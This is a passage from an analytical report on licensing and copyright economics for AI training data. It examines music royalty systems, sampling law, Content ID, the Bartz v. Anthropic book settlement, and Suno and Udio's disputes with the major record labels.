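Small songwriters complain more about where the money goes. PolicyRisk's *Copyright Office Keeps Music Royalty Collectives in Place* puts the MLC's matching rate at about 92%. Under the Act, the MLC eventually divides unclaimed royalties among known owners by market share, which favours large publishers. The Trichordist's *Artist Rights Institute and Abby North Press Copyright Office for Accountability* (2025) describes a filing in which an artists' group and a music publisher blamed the MLC for persistent faults in its data and asked the Copyright Office not to treat the renewal of the MLC's mandate as a formality. The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) renewed the mandate in June.

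### Sampling

None of these licences covers sampling, in which a musician copies part of an existing recording into a new one. A record has one copyright in the song and another in the recorded performance, often with different owners. The compulsory licence lets anyone record a new version of a whole song, but it doesn't cover the original recording or allow changes to the song's basic melody or character. Someone who samples a record therefore usually needs permission for both copyrights, and either owner can refuse.

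In the 1980s many hip-hop producers sampled without asking. In *Grand Upright Music v. Warner Bros. Records* (1991), a federal judge in New York blocked further sales of an album by the rapper Biz Markie, who had sampled Gilbert O'Sullivan's "Alone Again (Naturally)". Markie's side had asked for permission but released the record without it. In *Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films* (2005), the disputed sample came from a two-second guitar chord, which the producers had lowered in pitch and looped. The Sixth Circuit appeals court held that even a sample this short needs a licence from the owner of the recording. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in a 2016 case about a burst of horns in Madonna's "Vogue", so whether such a short sample needs a licence still depends on where the owner sues.

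The judges in *Bridgeport* did not expect owners to overcharge, reasoning that an owner couldn't get more for a sample than the musician would spend on replaying the same notes in a studio. An AI developer's cost of retraining or unlearning limits the price in the same way. The studio limit works well for a musician who hasn't finished the record yet.

The Verve negotiated from a much weaker position in 1997. "Bitter Sweet Symphony" uses a sample from an orchestral version of the Rolling Stones' "The Last Time". The band had permission to use the recording, but when its album was ready for release it still needed permission to use the song from ABKCO, Allen Klein's company. In the resulting deal, the band gave up all the songwriting royalties. Richard Ashcroft, its singer and songwriter, got nothing further from those royalties until Mick Jagger and Keith Richards handed over their share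 in 2019.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the song would earn 100 in songwriting royalties with the sample and 80 with newly written strings. Before recording, permission to use the sample would be worth at most 20. Once the album was finished, replacing the sample would also cost 90 in studio time and delayed sales, so permission would be worth up to 110, more than all the songwriting royalties. A band might accept such a deal because it still earns money from record sales and concerts.

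Record companies learned to clear samples before release, which reduces hold-up but doesn't help much with a track made from many samples. If ten owners each want 15% of the royalties, their demands add up to 150%.

Permission can also turn out to be too narrow. De La Soul filled *3 Feet High and Rising* (1989) and their other early albums with samples. The label's clearances dated from before digital music sales, and it was unclear whether those clearances covered downloads or streaming. The group also fell out with the label over how to split the revenue. The music company Reservoir bought the label in 2021, and the albums reached streaming services in March 2023. Until then, the owners of the sampled music earned nothing from streams of the albums.

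Sampling fits Merges's theory poorly. Large record companies regularly sample other people's records and license their own, so they are repeat players with strong property rights, yet no equivalent of ASCAP has come to dominate sampling. One likely reason is that a producer wants a particular drum break, whereas a bar owner seldom cares which song is playing. The owner of a famous recording would lose money by accepting an average price for it, and a producer has only one or two owners to ask, so separate negotiations are at least possible.

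### Content ID

YouTube's users upload far more video than anyone could clear in advance. US law protects a platform from damages for its users' infringement if it removes material when owners complain, among other conditions. The media company Viacom wasn't satisfied with this and sued YouTube for $1 billion in 2007. The same year, YouTube introduced Content ID, software that compares each new upload with copies of recordings and films that rights holders supply. When it finds a match, it blocks the video, gives the owner the video's advertising revenue or just tracks its viewing figures, depending on what the owner chose beforehand.

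YouTube processed 2.5 billion Content ID claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before, and rights holders chose to take the revenue in over 90% of cases (TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*). They had received more than $12 billion in total by December 2024. The total was $9 billion two years earlier, according to Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, so payments averaged roughly $1.5 billion a year. That is less than a dollar for each claim made in 2024, which is far too little to cover the cost of negotiating each one.

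Owners can still refuse, as under a property rule, but they rarely do. Uploaders have little say in the price. A claim over a short stretch of music can cost them the whole video's advertising revenue, much as the firm in Lemley and Shapiro's example lost sales of a $10 product over a $1 feature. But uploaders can often remove the song. Rijo (2026), in *YouTube gives creators 4 AI tracks to clear music copyright claims*, reports that creators outside the European Economic Area can now swap a claimed song for an AI-generated instrumental. An uploader who can remove the song has no reason to give up more revenue than it adds to the video.

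Uploaders disputed only 0.51% of claims in 2025, but that was 12.8 million disputes, and they won 67% of them. These figures don't measure how many claims were wrong, because many people won't bother to contest a claim on a video that earns very little, and those who do probably have stronger cases than average.

YouTube restricts access to Content ID because false claims could do a lot of damage at this scale. In 2025, 4,454 rights holders used it, while almost 300,000 filed removal requests through a web form. The form can get a video taken down but doesn't pay the rights holder. Small labels can often get access to Content ID through a distributor that takes a cut. In *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert tested the system by uploading several thousand private videos. They call the technology advanced and contrast it with the institutional arrangements around it.

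### Can anyone count uses in model training?

All these arrangements depend on someone being able to count or recognise a use. Under most of them, the user can also stop using the music if permission ends.

| Arrangement | What somebody can count or recognise | If permission ends |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory licence | copies sold, or streams | the company stops making copies |
| Blanket licence | performances, at least in a sample | the station plays other songs |
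| Cleared sample | part of a known recording | the label withdraws or remakes the track |
| Content ID | a match with a reference file | YouTube blocks the video, or the uploader replaces the song |
| Model training | files in the training data | the developer still has the trained weights |

A developer with good records can count how often it trained on each file, which would be enough for a fixed fee per work, like the two cents for a piano roll. But songwriters earn more when people play their songs more often, and developers can't track the use of a work in the same way. If a model answers a question about pruning roses, nobody can look up which gardening books it used, because training spread their effects across the weights. Researchers can try to estimate a document's influence on an answer, but an estimate is a weaker basis for royalties than a record of plays.

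Memorised passages are easier to deal with. A developer could compare its model's outputs with a library of reference texts, much as Content ID does with videos, and block the matches or pay for them. A writer whose book improved the model's answers without reappearing in them would get nothing.

A blanket licence would let developers pay a share of revenue without tracing individual works, and some collecting societies already sell licences for AI training. The societies still have to divide the money among copyright owners. Suppose a society has $100 million for a million works, half of them novels of 100,000 words and half articles of 1,000 words. If it pays equally for each work, each novel or article earns $100. If it pays by the word, a novel earns $198 and an article earns $2. Neither method measures how much a work contributed to the model.

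The society also has to know whom to pay. Music has collecting societies more than a century old and a database of 54 million songs, yet the MLC still can't match all royalties to the people owed them. Much of the text developers take from the web comes from people who have never registered a work. Large publishers and AI developers may well deal with each other often enough to build the kind of organisation Merges describes, but the author of a few forum posts has no reason to join one.

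The other difficulty is hold-up when a licence expires. The developer could avoid it by buying permanent rights for each model it trains, or a law could let a court set the fee, as the consent decrees do for ASCAP and BMI. In the earlier example, unlearning cost 32, including residual exposure. If a court set the fee for continued use at 10, the developer would pay it and leave the material in the model. If the fee were 40, the developer would unlearn the material, provided the court accepted incomplete removal as enough to end the fee.

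## Bartz v. Anthropic: a payment for pirated books that left the models in use

Anthropic began collecting books in 2021 without asking their owners. A judge later ruled that training on books was legal but that building a library from pirate websites was not. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over the downloads, in the largest known copyright settlement in the United States. It did not have to change or withdraw any model.

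### From pirate websites to used books

In early 2021 Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives this history in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025). He wrote that Anthropic could have bought books but wanted to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog".

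Anthropic later became wary of training on pirated books, but it kept the files. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey sent major publishers an email or two about licences and let the conversations lapse. His team then spent many millions of dollars on millions of print books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Engineers picked sets of pirated and scanned books to train particular models, and the company planned to keep every file permanently, including any it didn't use for training.

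Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024. By then the company had pirated at least two books by each of them. It also bought and scanned every book named in the lawsuit.

### Alsup's split ruling

On June 23, 2025, Alsup decided most of the fair use question without a trial, judging each kind of copying separately. Training was fair use because Anthropic used the books to build models that generate new text, a use he called "exceedingly transformative". Scanning the purchased books was fair use on the narrower ground that each digital file replaced a paper copy Anthropic owned and was not shared outside the company. But building a permanent library from pirated copies was not fair use, even if Anthropic later trained on some of them. A jury was due to decide the damages in December.

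Anthropic's output filter helped it win on the question of training. Alsup assumed that the models had memorised the authors' books almost word for word, as the authors argued. But they did not claim that any of this text had reached users, because Anthropic's software filtered what the models produced. Alsup compared the filter with the limits on snippets in Google's book search, and wrote that infringing outputs would have made this a different case.

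The authors also argued that unpaid training would deprive them of income from training licences. Anthropic replied that negotiating with owners would cost more than the deals were worth. Alsup accepted that a licensing market could develop but held that copyright law does not entitle authors to it. Under that reasoning, if a developer bought a book lawfully, the author cannot create a hold-up problem by threatening the developer with the cost of retraining.

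On July 17 Alsup certified a class action for the copyright owners of books in the LibGen and PiLiMi downloads. The plaintiffs had sued over nine books, and the class eventually covered nearly half a million. It excluded Books3 and included only books that had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and had been registered with the Copyright Office early enough for their owners to claim statutory damages.

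Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, to review the class and halt the case. The two sides agreed on settlement terms on August 25, 2025, before the court ruled. Alsup gave preliminary approval that September and later retired. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on July 20, 2026.

### How $3,000 a book compares

The parties' final list had 482,460 works, so the payment comes to $3,109 per work before fees. The usual minimum for statutory damages is $750 a work, but they can fall to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing, and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

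| Price applied to every listed work | Per work | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Used copy, illustrative price | $10 | $4.8 million |
| Minimum for innocent infringement | $200 | $96 million |
| Ordinary statutory minimum | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement | $3,109 | $1.5 billion |
| Maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

A Reuters report, carried by Claims Journal as *Judge Approves Anthropic’s $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), put the potential damages at trial in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Damages that high would have required a list of well over a million works. Even $72 billion was unlikely, because judges can reduce a verdict that is out of proportion to the harm.

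Anthropic had good reason to settle even if it didn't expect to owe anything close to the maximum. Suppose, using invented odds, that it had a 30% chance of owing nothing, a 60% chance of owing $750 a work and a 10% chance of owing $30,000, the maximum when infringement is not wilful. Its expected bill would be $3,450 a work, more than the settlement, and 87% of that would come from the 10% chance of owing $30,000. On the same odds, the authors would have a 30% chance of getting nothing.

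Alsup thought damages could have been very low. He pointed out that Anthropic could legally have bought books for $1 each and scanned them, so damages might have been "$1 or $5 or $10" a book, according to class counsel Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026). Those figures are closer to an owner's actual loss than to a likely award, because owners of registered works can choose statutory damages instead. But they give a rough idea of what Anthropic saved by not buying the books.

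At $10 each, seven million books would have cost $70 million, about 4.7% of the settlement. Leaving scanning costs aside, piracy would have had the lower expected cost only if Anthropic had put the chance of such a settlement below that percentage. Piracy also saved time, since Anthropic had its first pirated books about three years before it hired Turvey.

The settlement does not give Anthropic permission for future use, as a negotiated licence would have. Since Alsup's ruling, a publisher selling training licences has had to compete with used copies of its books. A developer might still pay for clean digital files or for permission to show users long passages, but it has little reason to pay thousands of dollars just to train on a book it can buy for $10.

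The $1.5 billion would also have paid for about three training runs the size of Grok 4's. But retraining would not have saved Anthropic that money, because the authors sued over copying that had already happened.

### What Anthropic has to do

Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi, along with any copies made from them. It has 30 days from the final judgment to do this, or longer if another legal duty requires it to preserve the files, and must then confirm the destruction in writing. It is paying the money in four instalments, the last due by September 2027.

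In return, owners of the listed works give up claims over downloading and copying up to August 25, 2025. The release includes past use of the books for training and related internal research, according to Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025). Owners keep all claims over a model's outputs, past or future, and over later conduct. Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) adds that Anthropic gets no permission for future training. Owners of unlisted books give up no claims.

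The agreement does not require Anthropic to retrain a model or make one unlearn a book. One author asked the court to order the deletion of Anthropic's models. Martínez-Olguín replied that this went beyond the settlement and quoted Anthropic's statement that no part of the LibGen or PiLiMi datasets was in the training corpus of any of its commercially released language models.

If the statement is true, those models did not train on the files Anthropic has to destroy, so there was nothing from those files to remove from them. But Alsup had found that Anthropic used parts of both collections to train language models. Both accounts can be true if the models he described were internal ones that the company never released.

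The statement does not mention Books3. A released model may also have trained on a scanned print copy of a listed book, which Alsup allowed, so its ability to recite the book would not prove the statement false. The statement also does not rule out indirect benefits from pirated books. Anthropic had tested how different sets of pirated and purchased books affected training, and it could have applied the results to later models. A released model could also have picked up, through distillation, some of what an internal model learned from pirated books.

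No court has tested the statement at trial. During the fair use dispute, Anthropic handed over a spreadsheet showing what data went into various models and then took it back, and Alsup held the resulting gaps against the company. But the authors' lawyers had a court-approved procedure for inspecting training data and obtained more than two million pages of documents before settling, so they had much more information than the public has when they accepted the statement.

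The case is weak evidence that developers will pay to keep a model that contains contested material. Anthropic says its commercial models were never trained on these files, and Alsup had already ruled that training was legal. In the rule from the first section, damages for past use (D) were $1.5 billion and the cost of dealing with future use was zero.

### Supporters, objectors and appeals

At the preliminary hearing, Alsup called the award very good "for what was done here". The main American and Canadian writers' organisations and several publishers' associations also supported the deal. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) stresses that authors gave up little compared with the rejected Google Books settlement.

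By April 2026 owners had claimed 91.3% of the listed works, and the owners of 1,802 works had opted out. That claim rate is unusually high for a class action, but some owners may have filed without thinking the price was fair, because filing was easy and the alternative was to sue Anthropic separately. About a hundred authors and publishers who opted out have sued.

Many objectors thought the payment was too small compared with either the $150,000 maximum or the books' value to Anthropic. Some doubted that it would deter such a rich company. At the rate Epoch AI estimates for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spends $1.5 billion on computing and infrastructure in about two weeks. Still, a penalty of twenty times the price of the books should deter a developer that expects to be caught. The US District Court for the Northern District of California answered these objections by citing the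 risk that the authors would lose at trial or wait years for appeals.

Other complaints came from authors and foreign publishers whose books were not on the list, often because nobody had registered them in time. Authors Alliance says in *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) that the most substantial objections came from outside the settlement. Martínez-Olguín held that these owners had no standing to object because they kept their claims. But owners without timely registration can't get statutory damages, and a claim for the price of one book is hardly worth taking to court. This settlement pays nothing for unregistered books, although the freelance settlement paid a little for unregistered articles.

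Martínez-Olguín cut the lawyers' fees from the $187.5 million they requested to $101.6 million. Fees and running costs take about 8% of the fund, compared with a third in the freelance settlement. That leaves about $3,127 for each claimed work, before interest, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update*. Authors whose publishers still hold the rights usually split this equally with the publisher, which many authors resent. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list and could receive about $21 million.

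By early September 2026 there were three appeals, two of them from law firms that wanted a share of the fees. The third came from a class member who objected to the exclusion of unregistered books, the size of the payments and the fees. The court told this class member to refile in the proper form. Payments cannot start until any appeal against the settlement is over, though Writer Beware thought a dispute limited to fees might not delay them.

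### Why a developer would buy the book

The settlement and the ruling together make the source of a book matter more than its presence in the training data. Suppose a book would add $50 of value to a developer's models, and a used copy costs $10 to buy and scan. A developer that leaves the book out gains nothing. Downloading it from a pirate site gains the developer $50 but risks a bill of about $3,000, while buying and scanning it leaves the developer $40 ahead. Under Alsup's ruling, leaving a book out makes sense only if it would add less value than it costs to buy and scan.

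Authors receive nothing when a developer buys used copies of their books, and they cannot keep a book out of training by refusing to license it, because the developer can buy a copy from someone else. One objector asked the court to stop Anthropic from training on scanned books, but Alsup had already ruled that this was legal.

Developers also cannot buy every kind of text. Anthropic told Alsup that it could not have bought some of the other material it copied. When nobody sells a text by the copy, a developer still has to choose between licensing it, leaving it out and taking the legal risk.

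### Fair use after three rulings

The settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review Alsup's ruling on training. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, even in the same court, though Aparna Sridhar, Anthropic's deputy general counsel, told Reuters that Alsup's "remains the law today".

A second judge in that court, Vince Chhabria, reached a similar result much more reluctantly in *Kadrey v. Meta*, also in June 2025. Authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Chhabria ruled for Meta because of weaknesses in the authors' evidence and arguments, but he stressed that training is not always fair use. He is the California judge who, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), said such copying will often be illegal.

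The two judges disagreed mainly about competition. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* argued that AI models would produce a flood of books competing with their own. Alsup assumed this was true but compared their objection to complaining that schools teach children to write well. Chhabria thought such a flood could be the kind of harm that defeats fair use, if authors could prove it. A future plaintiff with good sales data might therefore win before Chhabria and lose before a judge who agrees with Alsup.

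*Kadrey* has since turned to how Meta got the books. Meta used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file can also upload pieces of it to others. In March 2026 Chhabria let the authors add a claim that Meta had helped other people infringe in this way, according to National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026). A developer that wins on training can still have to pay a large sum for how it collected the data, as Anthropic did.

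On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit became the first appeals court in this line of cases to rule against an AI developer. Ross Intelligence had trained a rival legal search tool on material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points in court opinions. Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026) reports that the court upheld a 2025 ruling that this was not fair use. The decision binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but not those in California.

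The Rio Times reports that the Third Circuit distinguished Ross's search tool from generative AI. Alsup had drawn the same distinction when he declined to follow the earlier ruling against Ross. The *Ross* decision therefore most threatens developers whose products do the same job as the material they trained on. Two American music trade bodies had argued in a brief in the case that training an AI model on copyrighted works to create a competing product can never be fair use.

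A developer deciding whether to exclude a book has to guess which of these rulings a future court will follow. With the first section's invented figures and a 0.3 chance of a dispute, exclusion is cheaper only if the developer puts its chance of losing that dispute above 53%. A chatbot company in California that bought its books and blocks copied passages could reasonably put its chance lower, but a company that trains on a publisher's database to build a rival database probably could not.

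These figures leave out legal fees, which a small developer may not be able to afford even if it has a good case. Ross shut down its service in 2021 because of the cost of the lawsuit, four years before the trial court rejected its fair use defence.

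## Suno and Udio: replacing a model after settling with record labels

Anthropic settled without changing a model, but Suno, whose software turns written descriptions into songs with vocals, had to promise Warner Music that it would shut down its models and build new ones. Its rival Udio settled with Universal on different terms. Both companies still face lawsuits, including one over Suno's replacement model.

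### The lawsuits and the settlements

On June 24, 2024, labels owned by Universal, Sony and Warner, the three largest music companies, sued Suno in Massachusetts and Udio in New York. Akin Gump's *Copyright Allegations Levied Against Music Generators* (2024) explains that these cases concerned whole recordings, whereas music publishers had earlier sued Anthropic over lyrics. The complaint against Suno listed 560 recordings. Suno conceded that it had trained on tens of millions of recordings, which "presumably included" some of the labels' own, and argued that the training was fair use.

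The three companies then went separate ways.

| | Suno | Udio |
|---|---|---|
| Warner | settled, November 2025 | settled, November 2025 |
| Universal | still suing | settled, October 2025 |
| Sony | still suing | still suing |

Udio accepted what Universal calls a walled garden, in which users can make songs but cannot download them or distribute them elsewhere. The two companies also announced a new service for 2026, with a model trained on licensed music, and Udio kept its existing service running under these restrictions in the meantime. In September 2026 Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, still described revenue from Udio's new platform as yet to come, according to a staff note quoted in Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters*. Udio therefore began by restricting what leaves its service, which, like an output filter, does not change the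 model's weights.

Suno's settlement with Warner on November 25, 2025 required it to replace its existing models with licensed ones during 2026, as The Rundown AI's *Suno launches v6 with music partners and plans paid fan remixes* reports. Suno capped monthly downloads but did not end them, and its chief music officer, Paul Sinclair, argued publicly for "open studios, not walled gardens". We Rave You's *Suno and Udio vs. the major labels* (2026) gives Suno's refusal to end downloads as the reason Universal has not settled with it.

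Universal's position makes sense if it worries mostly about competition. A model trained on licensed music can produce just as many rival songs as one trained on copied music. In their latest complaint, Universal and Sony cite the streaming service Deezer's report that AI tracks made up more than half of its daily uploads in July 2026. A walled garden limits such uploads by keeping songs on the platform where they were generated, which retraining alone doesn't do.

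### What went into v6

Suno released its new v6 models on September 9, 2026, and retired the old ones the same day. Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, said the company had trained v6 "entirely from scratch" and without any data from Universal or Sony, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models in partnership with WMG, BMG* (2026). Warner chose which of its recordings to hand over. In Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*, Brody said the training data at launch consisted of Warner's music and data from Suno's users. Suno was still adding music from BMG and from Believe, a distributor for independent musicians, whose artists can choose whether to take part.

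Suno avoided the expensive part of filtering, which is searching the old collection for contested songs. It started with an empty collection and added only files that a partner supplied. The labels did carry out such a search to learn which of their recordings Suno had used, running its training data through Audible Magic, a service that recognises recordings by their sound. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony seek to add 61,000 copyrighted works to Suno lawsuit* reports that they complained of a "costly and burdensome" review and said it had turned up millions of matches.

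The same technique could check Brody's account of v6 if a court gave the labels access to the new training files. Outsiders can't currently verify it. In May 2026 Suno asked the court to seal the number of audio files it had trained on, arguing that rivals could use the figure to benchmark their own systems (AI Musicpreneur's *AI Music News* (2026)). Much of what the public knows about the old training data comes from a hacker, who told 404 Media that Suno had taken songs and lyrics from YouTube Music, Deezer and the lyrics site Genius, along with stock music libraries and podcasts (*Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius*).

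### Why Suno could afford a new model

Suno regularly replaces its models, so it would have paid for a successor even if nobody had sued. Leaving recordings out of the new model therefore added only the cost of filtering and the loss of whatever value those recordings would have brought.

The training run must also have been small by the standards of language models. By February 2026 Suno had more than two million paying subscribers and $300 million in annual recurring revenue, and it raised over $400 million that year at a valuation of $5.4 billion. A company of that size could hardly have spent close to the $490 million that Epoch AI estimates for training Grok 4.

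The timing probably saved Suno more than the small size did. Warner's settlement gave Suno time to build a replacement, which it launched 288 days later, and it kept selling the old models until then. At $300 million in revenue a year, 288 days without a product would have cost it about $237 million. Lost sales of this kind caused most of the hold-up in Lemley and Shapiro's patent example.

Suno calls v6 its best model yet, even though it was trained without the recordings of Universal and Sony, which together own a large part of the world's popular music. Asked how that was possible, Brody told Music Business Worldwide that much of the improvement comes from the design of the models and the way Suno tunes them to listeners' preferences, rather than from training data.

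Brody may well be right, but v6 is poor evidence for his claim. Suno changed the design, the tuning and the training data together, so a better design could have made up for a loss in quality from the smaller collection. To measure that loss, Suno would have to train the v6 design twice, with and without the Universal and Sony recordings, and have listeners compare the results. Brody also has a reason to understate the recordings' value, since Suno may still have to buy a licence for them.

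The price a label can charge for future training depends on which other labels have already signed. Suppose, using invented figures, that the first major catalogue adds 100 to the value of a music model, the second adds 30 and the third 10, because each new catalogue overlaps more with music already used in training. Three labels bargaining together could withhold 140 in value. Once Warner has signed, Universal and Sony can withhold 40 between them, and whichever signs last can withhold only 10. Each label therefore has a reason to sign before the others. Labels that haven't signed still have their claims for past copying, though, and another label's settlement doesn't reduce those claims.

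### Nine billion dollars, on paper

In May 2026 Universal and Sony asked to add 61,026 recordings to their lawsuit against Suno. At the maximum of $150,000 per recording for wilful infringement, damages for these could have reached about $9.2 billion, compared with $84 million for the original 560, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*. Suno objected that the labels were trying to multiply the size of the case just as the exchange of evidence was ending. The labels blamed Suno for the delay, because it had refused to say which recordings it had used.

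Judge F. Dennis Saylor refused the request on August 18 but suggested a separate lawsuit. The labels filed one a month later covering 60,202 recordings (PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno*, 2026), and the court assigned it to Saylor too. A New York judge likewise refused to let Sony add 30,442 recordings to its case against Udio, and in July Sony filed a new suit covering 30,117 (Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again, asserting over 30,000 recordings*). The refusals prevented some delay in the first two cases but hardly reduced the sums at stake.

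| Price per recording | First Suno case (560) | Both Suno cases (60,762) |
|---|---|---|
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $420,000 | $46 million |
| $3,109, as in the Anthropic settlement | $1.7 million | $189 million |
| $150,000, the wilful maximum | $84 million | $9.1 billion |

The maximum is about 30 times Suno's annual revenue and 1.7 times its valuation. Suno could not pay it, and its investors can lose no more than they put in, so any amount above the company's value adds little to their fear of losing. At the price Anthropic paid per work, the two cases would cost Suno less than eight months of revenue. But the labels say the listed recordings are only a small fraction of those Suno copied. A million recordings at that price would cost $3.1 billion.

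The labels also have a claim over how Suno got the music. Suno admits it took audio from YouTube with YT-DLP, a free downloading program. US law forbids bypassing some technical locks on copyrighted material, and the labels say YouTube's "rolling cipher", which is meant to prevent downloads, is such a lock. They want up to $2,500 for each breach. That could add $150 million if the claim covered every recording in the second suit, though the labels allege breaches for only many of them. Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit after judge gives all clear* (2026) suggests the claim may also make it easier to defeat the fair use defence. Suno disputes the labels' standing to bring the claim.

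On October 30 Suno asked Saylor to pause the second case until he rules on fair use in the first (PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026)). The same day, Saylor gave both sides until June 22, 2027 to file their main motions in the first case, so he is unlikely to rule on fair use until at least three years after the labels sued.

None of this depends on which model Suno now sells, and other rights holders have kept suing over its old ones. *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement* (Chen, 2026) reports that the music publisher Round Hill filed in August 2026 for damages that it says could exceed $1 billion, and that owners of rights in Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music sued in the autumn. Suno also faces lawsuits from collecting societies in Denmark and Canada, and in July it lost to a German society in Munich.

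### What v6 inherited

Universal and Sony aimed part of their second lawsuit at v6, which they call "the fruit of the same poisoned tree". *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) reports that they accuse Suno of distillation, meaning that it trained v6 to reproduce what the old models had learned. They cite an interview in which Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, said that v6 draws on the outputs and user data of earlier versions.

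Suno told Music Business Worldwide that this user data is preference data. Each time someone asks for a song, Suno makes two versions and records signals of which one the user liked better. A choice between two songs carries far too little information to convey a melody. But the choice is useless without the songs themselves, which the old models generated.

A developer can use such choices in at least two ways. It can train a separate program to predict which of two songs people will prefer, then adjust the new model to produce songs that the program scores highly. The new model never has to imitate the old models' songs, though the scores depend partly on comparisons between them. Or the developer can train the new model on the winning songs themselves. That would be distillation, and it could pass on anything the old models had learned from a Universal recording and put into a winning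 song.

Suno's public statements don't settle which of these it did. The company has denied using audio that users uploaded, which is different from the audio its models generated. Its terms of service allow it to train on both. In its reply to the lawsuit, Suno listed its community's "creations" and preferences among the things v6 learned from, according to Begeek's *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026). Suno says the labels' claims are wrong on both the facts and the law, and its training records could show who is right.

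Engineers also remember what worked. Brody called "the accumulation of the team's learnings" the most important ingredient of v6, and the team gained that knowledge by building models on tens of millions of recordings. Retraining a model would not remove it; the company would have to hire different people. A court that barred infringers from using such knowledge would in effect bar them from ever competing again, which seems a very heavy penalty for copying.

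If the labels win on v6, Suno will again have a product in service that rights holders can demand it stop offering, as it did before the settlement. But the labels would have less leverage this time, because users have been comparing pairs of v6 songs since September. If, hypothetically, a million users make ten choices a month, Suno would collect 120 million new comparisons in a year and could leave the old ones out of its next model with little loss. However, the new comparisons would be free of the labels' claims only if v6 is, so the labels could make the same argument against the next model.

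A different group of plaintiffs objects to what v6 can produce rather than how it was trained. The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three others sued on September 1 over the commercial use of artists' names and likenesses. Sixteen more artists, including The Chicks, have since joined, and the judge has refused to dismiss the case (Houghton (2026), in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*). Suno says it blocks requests for a song in the likeness of a known artist. The amended complaint alleges that entering Carl Craig's name into v6 still produces Detroit techno, the style he is known for (송 (2026), in *수노 v6 “라이선스 음악만 학습” 내세웠지만…이름 넣자 스타일 모방곡 나왔다는 주장*). Suno denies imitating anyone's style.

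Even if the allegation is true, it doesn't show that v6 trained on Craig's recordings. A model could connect his name with the genre through a tag on someone else's licensed track, much as CommonCanvas could draw Mickey Mouse without licensed pictures of him, so leaving out an artist's recordings is a poor way to keep a model from imitating them.

### Could Suno have unlearned the recordings?

Suno could have kept its old models and tried to remove the influence of the recordings it had no licence for, which is called unlearning. Research on unlearning in music has only just begun. *No Encore* (2025), which claims to be the first application of unlearning to music generation, tested existing methods on a trained text-to-music model. It aimed to remove the influence of part of the training data without making the model's music worse, and it reports preliminary results.

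Unlearning usually aims at a narrow target, such as one series of novels, and protects everything else. Suno would have had to remove far more, because the labels count millions of their recordings among the tens of millions in its training collection. If the target were a tenth of the training music, Suno would have to remove what the model learned about snare drums from thousands of Universal records while keeping what it learned from thousands of Warner records that use them in the same way. The most convincing test of success would be to compare the result with a model trained without the recordings, but Suno would have to train that model first and could then sell it instead.

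Unlearning also would not have addressed the labels' complaint, because they are suing over copies that Suno made for training, and changing the weights later does not undo that copying. US copyright in a recording covers only the recorded sounds, so a new track that merely resembles an old one does not infringe that copyright. Unlearning would have helped more against claims from songwriters and publishers, whose rights cover melodies and lyrics that a model might repeat.

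Suno discarded its old weights and trained v6 from scratch, but Universal and Sony still sued over traces of the old models. The labels would have had a much easier argument if Suno had kept those weights and adjusted them. This suggests that unlearning might have cost little but would have left Suno with almost as much legal risk as not changing the model. Warner's settlement called for replacement in any case.

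### Who gets the money

Suno now shares part of its revenue with its partners, which are responsible for passing it on. It won't say what percentage it shares, but every 10% of its revenue would come to $30 million a year. According to MusicRadar's *Suno has rebuilt its AI music models from scratch with licensed music*, Kyncl told Warner's staff that artists and songwriters will share in what Suno's subscribers pay, but neither Warner nor BMG has disclosed how much an individual will receive or how they will divide the money.

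In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, the performers' union, sued Warner and Universal over money from their AI settlements (Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026)). A label that owns a recording can settle a lawsuit over it and license it for training without involving the session player who performed on it. In the Anthropic settlement, by contrast, a judge approved the terms and the price for each book was published.

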